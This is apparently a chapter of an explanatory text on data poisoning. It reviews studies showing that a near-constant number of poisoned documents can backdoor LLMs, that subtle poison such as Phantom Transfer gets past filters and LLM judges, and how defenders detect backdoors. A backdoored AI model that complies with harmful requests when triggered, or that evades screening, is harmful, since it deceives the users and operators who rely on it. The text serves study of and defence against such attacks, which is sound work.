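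In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token of text that comes mostly from the public web. Larger models get more text, and a common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models are therefore harder to poison if the attacker has to control a fixed share of the text. In a 2024 study of such attacks, Yiming Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker control of 0.1% of the pretraining data.

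In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. The group included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and data, or 24 with the three poison counts. They trained each of the 24 three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

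Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful questions, for example, could be measured only after the model had been trained to refuse them.

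The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the 13-billion-parameter model trained on. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
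| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two continuations. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They read the outputs and judged the text noticeably broken if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

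With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The experiments included no number between 100 and 250, so the smallest sufficient number for this behaviour could be anywhere in that range. The backdoor appeared at about the same point in training for all sizes, most clearly with 500 documents. At that point every model had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents, but the largest had been trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

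These runs do not cleanly show whether the count or the rate of poisoned examples matters, because the larger models had both more clean text and more parameters. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so the extra parameters might have strengthened the poison about as much as the extra text weakened it. The small models trained on half or twice the usual amount of text help separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range.

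### Holding the model fixed

Two further sets of experiments kept the model the same and varied the mix of poisoned and clean data. In the first, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved during training. They resumed training from the halfway point for 300 steps and planted a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. The poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, which at 1,024 examples per step is about 300 to 15,000 poisoned examples in total. The backdoor worked about equally well at different rates once the model had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

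They also poisoned copies of Pythia saved early, halfway and near the end of training, keeping the size of the training steps constant. All three copies learned the backdoor after about four batches made up entirely of poison, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on.

For the second set, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refuses harmful requests, so that it would comply when the request contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

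attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

Under this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%. The count grows extremely slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Souly and colleagues warn against using this formula far outside the tested range, because many others would fit about as well. For Pythia, their fitted formula did not depend on the amount of clean data.

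The researchers repeated the fine-tuning test on GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune without revealing the training procedure. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. This is useful evidence about poisoning when the training procedure is hidden, although the researchers could still set the batch size and scale the number of training steps.

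Raising the step-size setting from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% from 90 to 20. In the tests on Llama, poison was most effective when it was spread evenly through the training data. It mostly failed when it all came at the beginning, or at the end of a run whose steps got smaller over time. An attacker who cannot see the training procedure doesn't know the step size or the order of the data, so she would have to plant more than the minimum number of examples.

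### What later training does to the backdoor

After pretraining a language model, a company trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing it. The attacker's backdoor has to survive this training.

In the Pythia experiments, training for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text slowly reduced the attack success rate. How quickly it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and found no clear pattern. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

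Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples pushed the attack's success rate below 30%, and for Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. But these examples addressed the planted behaviour directly. Real safety training does this for harmful requests, but would not do it for a behaviour nobody has thought of. Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated an attack that lasts through realistic later training.

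*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a different result for models that later act as agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack's reported success rate was only 0.2% directly after pretraining, so anyone who tested the model then would have concluded that the attack had failed. The rate rose to 22.5% after the model had learned to follow instructions, and was still 20.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

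At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Even the lower rate is three times the share that 250 documents had in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. This suggests that some behaviours need more poison than gibberish does. It does not refute the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters, because a low rate in a smaller body of text may also mean very few documents, and each result comes from a single training run.

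Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as gibberish, a change of language, or compliance with a request, and left open whether complex ones need more examples. *PoisonForge* (2026) found that some behaviours were much easier to teach than others when only ten poisoned examples were available for fine-tuning. Ten examples could teach models to insert years or places into their answers. The examples for years contained seven different years, but the models produced 39 different ones on average. Models did not generalise in this way with names of people, and longer planted texts were harder to teach than shorter ones.

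### Why the count mattered more than the rate

Souly and colleagues showed that, in their settings, an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They did not show why, but they propose an explanation based on an exception in the Pythia results. When they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and that extra examples in the same step add less than they would in separate steps. They call this a hypothesis and recommend further work on it.

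The hypothesis does not explain why clean data failed to remove the poison's effect. A likely reason is that the unusual trigger phrases in these experiments hardly ever occur in ordinary text, just as the watermark appeared in no clean photograph. The spam filter's poison, by contrast, consists of words that legitimate mail also contains. Every legitimate message with one of these words weakens the attack, so the attacker needs to supply a share of the mail rather than a fixed number of messages. In the table of word scores, 101 attack messages moved a word's score from 0.09 to 0.68. If the mailbox were ten times as large, with ten times as many messages containing that word, the same 101 messages would move it only to 0.23.

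If this is right, a backdoor with a common phrase as its trigger should need more poison in a larger body of text. Souly and colleagues' experiments cannot confirm this because they used only rare triggers.

Clean data can also work against a backdoor indirectly, because training on it changes parameters that the backdoor uses. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found signs of this in fine-tuning. The planted behaviour was to answer "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B showed the behaviour after training on 500 poisoned examples but not after training on 400. Gemma-3-4b-it needed far more. In a training set of 30,000 examples, 750 poisoned ones never produced the behaviour. With 1,500, the highest success rate in each run averaged 4.7%, and with 3,000 it averaged 42.7%.

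In a training set of fixed size, the success rate first rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew, so some dilution with clean data helped the attacker. This fits the idea that poison works better when more training steps contain some of it. But with 500 poisoned examples, the success rate fell once there was so much clean data that the average batch contained less than one of them. Almost every poisoned example then has a step to itself, so adding clean data doesn't spread the poison over more steps and only lengthens the gaps between poisoned steps, during which the model can forget. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples.

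Forgetting alone does not explain the pretraining results, however. When Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, an average of 48 million tokens separated one from the next in the 600-million-parameter model's training data, compared with about a billion in the 13-billion-parameter model's. The backdoor formed just as well in the larger model. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document or forget it more slowly, but the main experiment cannot separate these explanations because it increased model size and the amount of text together. A clearer test would train models of one large size on very different amounts of text, with the same 250 poisoned documents in each.

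## Experiments with defenders who see the data but not the attack

The sign company can inspect all of its training photographs but does not know which are poisoned, or whether any are. The partition certificates described earlier limit the damage without looking for the poison. Most other defences for a company in this position, including TRIM and the SpamBayes defence, try to find and drop the bad examples before training the final model.

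### Distance from the centre of a class

The simplest filter represents each example as a list of numbers, averages the lists in each class to find its centre, and discards the examples farthest from the centre of their own class. Suppose the legitimate messages in a mailbox contain the word "meeting" three times on average and "prize" hardly ever, so the centre is (3, 0). A genuine message with five "meetings" and one "prize" lies √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, from the centre. An attacker who wants "prize" to look innocent adds messages that contain three "meetings" and 30 "prizes" and are labelled as legitimate. These lie 30 from the centre, so a cut-off of 10 removes them. Even if they make up 3% of the class, they move the centre only to (3, 0.9), so the filter still removes them.

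Messages with six "prizes" would pass the same filter, though the attacker would usually need more of them to get the same effect.

The defender needs no trusted data for this but has to choose the cut-off, usually by deciding what share of each class to discard. As with TRIM, this means guessing the poison rate. If the company guesses too high, it will also discard genuine photographs, probably including the snow-covered and badly lit signs that the model most needs to learn from. It also has to assume that the poison lies far from the centre of its class. The photographs with yellow squares may not, because a speed-limit sign with a small sticker still looks mostly like an ordinary one.

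### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for poison in the features that the network learns. They had tried their method directly on the pixels, but ordinary pictures differ so much that a small mark was lost among the differences. The mark stands out much more in the learned features. It is enough on its own to predict the attacker's label, so training strengthens the network's response to it.

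Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the features that a late layer of the network computes for each.
3. Subtract the average of these features from each example's features.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most. (This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one row per example.)
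5. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores.
6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Suppose the features of clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and those of poisoned examples have the same spread but are centred 11 units away. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the variance along the line between the two centres is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 11², or about 6.7, so the fourth step finds this line. The overall average lies 0.55 units from the clean centre and 10.45 from the poisoned one, so clean examples score about 1.3 on average and poisoned ones about 110.

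Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between their centres is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. In the example, 6/0.05 is 120 and 11² is 121, so the condition just holds. If only 0.05% of the class were poisoned, the centres would have to be about 110 units apart to meet it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work at smaller distances, though the groups still have to be farther apart when poison is rarer.

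The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images. Each run added 250 or 500 falsely labelled images from one class to another, each with a small mark. In the 16 main runs, the attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9% before the removal step. Removal left no poisoned images in nine runs and at most 57 in the others. After retraining, the network put marked images in the attacker's class at most 0.8 percentage points more often than a network trained only on clean data. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% to 93%.

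The run with the most leftover images, 57, had the weakest backdoor, at 74%. The run with the next most, 24, had the next weakest, at 83%. This fits the explanation of why the method works, because a network that has only partly learned the mark separates marked images less clearly.

The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method removes one and a half times that number from every class, because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 500, it removes 7,500 of the 50,500 images, or about 15%. The defender also has to pick a layer. Tran and colleagues report results for the layer where the method removed the most poisoned images on average, but a defender can't choose a layer that way without knowing which images are poisoned. They found, though, that many of the later layers worked.

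The method also assumes that the attack makes poisoned examples look different from the rest of their class inside the network. Falsely labelled pictures usually do. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on clean-label poison that never shows the trigger during training. The defender knew which class was poisoned. It contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method was set to flag 135. In most tests it flagged none of the poisoned images, which is worse than chance, since 135 images picked at random would include about 17 poisoned ones. In the best test it found almost half. The researchers explain that the network hardly separated the poisoned images from the genuine ones.

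Researchers still use and revise the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on code. Every attack tested on these models had a 100% success rate, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

### De-Pois and the price of not guessing

In *De-Pois*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wanted a filter that would work against any type of attack. They point out that the usual defences each fit only one type. For instance, the nearest-neighbour filter against clean-label poison fails when the attacker has also manipulated the labels, and TRIM works for regression but not for classification.

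De-Pois starts from a small set of examples that the defender trusts, such as those from users with a good record. It then works in three steps:

1. **Make more data.** A pair of networks learns to produce new examples that resemble the trusted ones. One network invents examples and the other tries to tell them from real ones, so both improve. A third network checks that each invented example fits its label.
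2. **Build a mimic.** A second pair of networks trains on the enlarged set. The half that judges examples becomes the "mimic model", a substitute for the model the defender would have got from clean data alone.
3. **Compare.** The mimic gives every example in the full training set a score, and the defender treats those below a cut-off as poisoned.

Chen and colleagues tested this on four datasets against four types of attack: clean-label poison aimed at one target, poison generated by a neural network, label flipping, and poison for regression. Accuracy and F1 score both averaged more than 0.9. The F1 score combines the share of poison that the filter finds with the share of the examples it flags that are actually poison.

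Such figures depend heavily on how much of the data is poisoned. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 90% of poisoned examples and 90% of clean ones. If 30% of the sign company's 50,000 photographs are poisoned, which Chen and colleagues give as a common upper limit in research, the filter flags 13,500 poisoned photographs and 3,500 clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.84. If 250 are poisoned, it flags 225 of them and 4,975 clean ones, so the F1 score falls to 0.08, and the company would lose about a tenth of its data by removing everything flagged.

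The tests support calling De-Pois "attack-agnostic" only in a limited sense, because none of the four attacks was a backdoor. De-Pois can find a poisoned example only if the mimic scores it as abnormal. The trusted set also has to be representative. If the company's trusted photographs all come from one district, genuine signs of a design used elsewhere may look like poison. De-Pois requires clean data instead of a guess at the attack, and whoever collects that data must have a reason, independent of the filter, to trust it.

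### When the attacker knows the filter

In the defence tests so far, nobody designed the poison to get past the filter in question. In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied an adaptive attacker who wants to reduce overall accuracy. She knows the clean training data, the test data, the training procedure and the filter. They considered five filters:

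| Filter | Examples it removes |
|---|---|
| Distance | Those far from the centre of their class |
| Slab | Those far from their class centre along the line that joins the two centres |
| Loss | Those that fit worst with a model trained on everything |
| Low-dimensional fit | Those that a few main directions of the data describe badly |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

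The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set, and the defender discarded 5% of each class. Older attacks failed against these defenses, but the new ones raised the test error of a linear spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The spam filter had 4,137 clean training messages, so the attacker added about 124. The defender removed more than 200 messages, enough to cover all the poisoned ones, but some of the poisoned messages stayed in the training set.

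The attacks use clusters of near-identical messages. A nearest-neighbour filter flags a message that is far from all the others, but the messages in a cluster are each other's neighbours. A cluster can also get past the loss filter, because fitting several copies reduces the model's total loss more than fitting a single odd message. Koh and colleagues prove that in some simple two-class models, copies of just two distinct points, one per class, can do as much damage as a more varied set. A filter based on distance from class centres is harder to evade, because a few examples hardly move the centres. But if the attacker knows where the centres are, she can also search for the most harmful poison that stays within the cut-off.

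An attacker who cannot see the data or the filter lacks much of the information this attack uses. She could still cluster her poison, which requires no knowledge of the victim. She could also estimate the class centres from similar public data and stay well inside the likely cut-off, though the poison would then do less damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' attacker beat several regression defences in much the same way, without knowing which one was in use. But Koh and colleagues did not test such an attacker, so their 24% is a worst case rather than a forecast. Their poison also consists of word counts that may not correspond to any sentence, and no human reads it. For the defender, the result means that a filter's success against old attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

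### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender far more information than any real defender would have. The victim is an AI company that fine-tunes a language model on up to 52,000 everyday requests with very short answers. The poisoned examples are meant to make the model favor a chosen target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They look harmless. In one, the request is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°".

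The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemma-3, and the open model OLMo-2. To measure success, they asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite president" and counted how often it named the target. With no defence, the models named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% for models trained on clean short answers.

They tried 11 defences, one of which is a control that removes 10% of the examples at random. Two of the others come in an ordinary and an informed version:

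- **Word frequency.** The defender removes examples with words that are unusually common compared with a reference set. In the informed version, the reference set is a clean copy of the same data.
- **Language-model judge.** A language model, GPT-5.1-mini, reads up to 1,000 examples, guesses what an attacker might be trying to do, and then removes examples that fit the guess. In the informed version, the researchers told it the target and how the poison had got into the data, and showed it some obvious cases.

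In another defence, GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every answer in case the poison lay in the exact wording. Four more defences turned each example into a list of numbers and looked for unusual examples or suspicious groups. The last was a classifier that the researchers had trained on thousands of real poisoned examples for these same targets.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after each defence, in per cent.

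| Defence | What the defender knew of the attack | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66 | 76 | 65 | 46 |
| Random removal | Nothing | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency | Nothing | 72 | 84 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency, informed | A clean copy of the data | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Judge | Nothing | 74 | 62 | 47 | 34 |
| Judge, informed | Target and method | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
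| Paraphrasing | Nothing | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Activation clustering | Nothing | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Spectral signatures | Nothing | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| SPECTRE | Nothing | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Isolation forest | Nothing | 50 | 68 | 76 | 32 |
| Trained classifier | Real samples of the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

The judge and the word-frequency filter flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about as often as they flagged clean ones. Poor filters don't explain this, because both caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor attack that used an odd trigger word, and informed judges caught all the poisoned examples in four subtler attacks.

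Averaged over all four models and targets, the attack's success rate was 56% after random removal, 48% after the informed judge and 36% after paraphrasing. Random removal is unlikely to have strengthened the attack, so the rise from 51% to 56% gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. Only paraphrasing clearly helped. It cut success by about a third, more than the "marginal" reduction the paper describes, but the attack still often worked.

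### How much the failed filters prove

In these main tests, every example in the training set was poisoned. The four defences that look for odd examples assume a clean majority, so here they had no normal examples to compare the poison with. The test of spectral signatures also differed from Tran and colleagues' method because it took features from a ready-made sentence model rather than from a network trained on the poisoned data. The method's failure here is weak evidence of how well it would find a small amount of the same poison.

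The informed judge is a fairer test because it checks each example against a description of the attack and doesn't need most of the data to be clean. But an attacker who controls a whole fine-tuning set, such as a supplier who publishes a dataset and waits for companies to use it, is much more powerful than one who slips a few documents into a web crawl.

Clean data weakened the attack. In a separate test on Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. The outcome therefore depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that it depended on their number. The attack also worked better when the poisoned examples answered more open requests. Gemma-3 named the target more than half the time with 5,000 poisoned answers to very open requests, such as "tell me a story", but less than 20% of the time with 5,000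 answers to moderately open ones. Success also varied unpredictably between targets and models. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan only 6% of the time. With one of the two Stalin datasets, no model named Stalin more than 2% of the time.

The researchers also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan makes the model favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 examples were clean. The informed judge and the paraphrasing also failed to stop this version. The reverse pairing, in which mentioning Catholicism was meant to make the model favour Reagan, worked much worse.

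Some traces of the poisoning showed up after training. Asking a model directly about its preferences raised suspicion in every test of the version without a trigger, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. This worked much less well when the liking depended on a trigger. The poison could also make models worse at other things. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 70% after training on clean short answers and between 50% and 64% after training on poisoned ones from the same source. The paper does not present this loss as a way to detect the attack. A company would notice it only if it knew what score to expect, and with data from another source the loss was small or absent.

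Draganov and colleagues report in a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, that the attack still worked after the informed judge removed anything that might be related to the target. This is good evidence against a simpler explanation from readers of an earlier post about the attack. They had noticed many phrases about "forging ahead" and crushing dissent in the Stalin data, and suggested that a few revealing examples might have carried all the poison. The evidence relies on the judge having found all such examples. The researchers admit they cannot point to the poison in the data even when they know the target. Their best guess is that language models learn shared associations between a subject and subtle habits of wording, which would explain why the same data affects different models.

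A reader who replied to the follow-up suggested that the poison rate mattered here because a general liking for Reagan has no rare trigger, so every clean answer pulls the model back towards its ordinary behaviour. Ordinary mail weakened the attack on SpamBayes in much the same way.

The defenders in the two studies failed for different reasons. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the defender did not know how the attacker had arranged the poison. A defender who knew that it consisted of a few repeated messages could have removed repeats, at least until the attacker added random variation to the copies. The informed judge in *Phantom Transfer* knew the target and the method but still could not tell which examples to remove. Someone who knows that the trigger is a yellow square can look for one in each photograph, but knowing that a dataset favours Reagan does not help a defender decide whether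 to remove the answer "59°".

The trained classifier did find a weak signal in single examples. It had to choose between clean data and the four targets, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The paper reports roughly 30% in one place and 40% in another. That is too low to clean a dataset one example at a time, but by combining the results from thousands of examples, a company could probably tell that a whole dataset was poisoned and refuse to use it. To train the classifier, the company would need samples of the actual poison, which a real defender is unlikely to have until somebody has caught the attack.

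## Experiments with defenders who can only query the finished model

The town that bought a finished sign reader for its buses can only show the model pictures and read its answers. Before installing the model, the town wants to check whether it has a backdoor, which researchers call "model-level" detection. Once the buses are running, the town also wants to check whether each new camera picture contains a trigger, which researchers call "input-level" detection.

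Both tasks concern only backdoors. If the poison makes the sign reader less accurate overall, or makes it misread only the stop sign outside the school, there is no trigger for these methods to find.

Many of the experiments measure AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For model-level detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A high AUROC means some cut-off score separates backdoored models from clean ones well, but the town still has to find that cut-off.

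### Measuring how small a change is enough

In *AEVA*, Guo, Li and Liu (2021) designed a detector for a defender who sees only the model's predicted label, not its confidence score. The defender also needs about 40 clean pictures of each class.

To make a clean model read a stop sign as a speed limit, one usually has to change many pixels. If the model has learned that a yellow square means "speed limit", a large change to a few pixels is enough. AEVA therefore estimates, for every label, the smallest change that produces it, and checks whether a few pixels account for most of that change. For the label "speed limit", it works as follows:

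1. **Find the boundary.** Blend a picture of a stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign, and adjust the proportions until the model's answer is about to switch.
2. **Probe around it.** Add small random changes to the blended picture. Count a change as +1 if the answer is "speed limit" and −1 if it is not, and average the changes with these signs. Pixels that affect the answer stand out in the average, and the others roughly cancel.
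3. **Build the change.** Use the result to push the stop sign towards "speed limit", with a penalty on the total change that favours altering few pixels.
4. **Record the peak.** Note the largest change to any single pixel. Repeat this for the other pictures, keep the highest peak for each class of starting picture, and add these peaks up.
5. **Compare the labels.** Do the same for every other label. A label whose total lies far above the median is suspicious.

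One picture is not enough, because in a preliminary test 47% of the peaks for the attacker's label were no higher than peaks for clean labels. If the pictures are independent, the chance that this happens with all six pictures is 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

Guo and colleagues tested a query-only detector on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three image collections. They counted a backdoored model as caught only if the detector named the right label and no others. The detector caught 91.7% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on each of the other two, and wrongly flagged between 0.8% and 4.6% of the clean models. A detector with access to the parameters classified at least 98% of models correctly.

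Half of the models in these tests had backdoors. If only 10 out of 1,000 models on sale had one, the CIFAR-10 rates would give about nine correct alarms and 46 false ones.

The method works less well against larger triggers, because the change spreads over more pixels. It also fails when the attacker plants backdoors for many labels, since no single label stands out. With three different triggers for the same label, detection fell to 48.3%. Adding up the five largest pixel changes, instead of taking only the largest, brought it back to 88.3%.

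Guo and colleagues reply that large triggers are either easy to see or, if faint, make the model fragile. In one experiment, a model had learned a faint trigger that covered the whole picture. Slight random noise made this model misclassify 67.8% of ordinary pictures, compared with 0.2% for a clean model, so the town could find such a backdoor with a much simpler test.

They also poisoned about 10% of the training data. Their proofs cover only simpler models and let the number of poisoned examples grow without limit. Neither the experiments nor the proofs show how sharp the peak would be after a few dozen stickers.

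They give no total number of queries. If each average in the second step takes 200 queries, as their settings suggest, a single step for every label and picture on a ten-class model takes 10 × 9 × 40 × 200 = 720,000 queries. With the 43 classes of German road signs, it would take more than 14 million. The defender can save queries by taking starting pictures from fewer classes. On a dataset with 200 classes, pictures from eight were enough to find most backdoors.

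### Trying out triggers

A more direct approach is to look for the trigger itself. A successful backdoor needs a trigger that works on almost any picture, so finding one is good evidence of a backdoor. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the defender the model's confidence scores, a few clean pictures and a list of templates. A template is a general kind of trigger, such as a patch of unknown position, size and pattern, a faint image blended over the whole picture, or a slight warping.

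The search tries one label and one template at a time:

1. Start with a random trigger, such as a blue patch in one corner.
2. Apply it to 32 clean pictures and score how well it produces the chosen label.
3. Make a small random change, such as moving the patch or recolouring a pixel, and score the new trigger.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, sometimes keep the change anyway, often at the start and hardly ever near the end.
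5. After 10,000 steps, treat the model as backdoored if the best trigger scores above 95%.

Simulated annealing accepts some bad changes early on, which helps the search escape from triggers that no single small change can improve.

The choice of score also matters. Suppose a patch lowers the model's confidence in "stop" from 90% to 60% and raises its confidence in "speed limit" from 5% to 30%. The patch has made progress, but the attack success rate is still zero because the model still answers "stop". The search therefore uses the average over all pictures of

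1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)),

where δ is the score for the chosen label minus the highest score for any other label, and λ sets how abruptly the result jumps from 0 to 1. With λ = 5, the patch raises the result from 0.01 to 0.18, so the search keeps it.

The search needs at least 10,000 × 32 = 320,000 queries for each label, or about 14 million for 43 road-sign classes and one template. On a downloaded model, the search took about a minute per label on one graphics processor. But if the town rents the model at a tenth of a cent per query, one template costs about $14,000.

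Popovic and colleagues tested it on 2,000 models from a public competition. It separated clean from backdoored models perfectly for blended triggers, and for patches on three of the four image collections. On handwritten digits, the AUROC for patches fell to 0.9. Some patches covered 10 × 10 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, enough to redraw a digit as an 8. A trigger like that also works on a clean model, so the search raised false alarms.

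AEVA did little better than guessing when retested against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture. DeBackdoor found every WaNet backdoor, but it searched over the range of settings given in WaNet's original paper. A defender who had never heard of warping attacks would not have that range to search.

The search did worse when the trigger worked on only one class of picture. On road signs, it caught all such backdoors that used patches, 76% of those that used blended images and 74% of those that used colour filters. The method is attack-agnostic only within its list of templates. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software and acknowledge that it may miss a new kind of attack until somebody writes a template for it.

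### Comparing the model with home-made ones

A defender without templates can train some clean and some backdoored models and check which group the purchased model resembles. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, do this with a detector called BPROM, which uses the sign reader for a task it was not trained to do.

The town might shrink photographs of animals and vehicles, put each one inside a frame of coloured noise, and submit them to its road-sign model. It treats the answer "stop" as "aeroplane" and "no entry" as "cat", and adjusts the noise until the model classifies the photographs as accurately as possible. Huang and colleagues argue that this works less well on a backdoored model, because a trigger can move any picture into the attacker's class. That class therefore borders all the others inside the model, which distorts the arrangement of classes that the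 frame has to use.

The town doesn't know how well a clean model would do the new job, so it needs models for comparison:

1. Train about 20 models on the town's own clean photographs of signs, half of them normally and half with a backdoor that it plants itself.
2. Fit a frame to each of these models and to the purchased one. For the purchased model, use a search that needs only its confidence scores.
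3. Show every model the same framed pictures, and train a classifier to tell from the scores which of the 20 models have backdoors.
4. Apply the classifier to the purchased model's scores.

The average AUROC was 1.000 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clean pictures, and 0.983 on road signs. The detector also caught attacks that differed from the one planted in the comparison models. Training 20 comparison models took 4.8 hours for one common architecture. The paper doesn't report how many queries it took to fit the frame.

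These results are hard to reconcile with others in the same paper. The main tests on CIFAR-10 included a blended trigger in 0.3% of the training set, which the detector found perfectly. In a separate test, the AUROC was only 0.607 with blended triggers in 5% of the training set, and it reached 1.000 only at 20%. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe detection as stable. In another test, a small trigger worked on 1.6% of pictures, yet the AUROC was again 1.000. A detector that performs perfectly against a backdoor that hardly works may be detecting some other difference in how the researchers trained the two groups of models.

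Huang and colleagues state that their method struggles with "all-to-all" backdoors, in which the trigger makes the model mistake each class for a different one, such as "stop" for "no entry" and "no entry" for "speed limit". It also scored lower against two clean-label attacks, between 0.78 and 1.00.

Comparison models create another difficulty, because the town may not know which architecture the supplier used. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, December 2025) tested two older detectors that had been trained on collections of clean and backdoored models. On road signs, their AUROCs were 0.92 to 0.98 for a simple architecture included in those collections, but 0.47 to 0.54, close to chance, for MobileNetV2, which was not included.

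ArcGen shows each model a set of optimised pictures and passes the model's confidence scores through extra layers meant to remove traces of the architecture. During training, a second network learns to predict the architecture from the output of these layers, while the layers learn to prevent correct predictions. The training also makes the layers' outputs more similar for models with the same backdoor but different architectures. In tests on 16,896 models, ArcGen improved detection on unfamiliar architectures by 42.5% in the best case.

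ArcGen assumes that the defender knows the distribution of the training data. In the experiments, the defender received 45% of the training set, or about 17,600 photographs for the road signs, and trained 1,536 models. A town with that much data and computing power could probably train its own sign reader.

### Screening one picture at a time

SCALE-UP, which Junfeng Guo and other researchers published in 2023, checks single inputs. When a bus takes a picture of a sign, the method works like this:

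1. Show the picture to the model and note the label.
2. Multiply all the pixel values by 2, then by 3, and so on, cutting them off at maximum brightness, and show the model each of these brighter copies.
3. Flag the picture if most of the copies keep the original label.

Brightening gradually washes out an ordinary sign, so the model's answer tends to change. A trigger often has such a strong effect that the answer stays the same on the brighter copies. With five copies, the check takes six queries per picture, and the town doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

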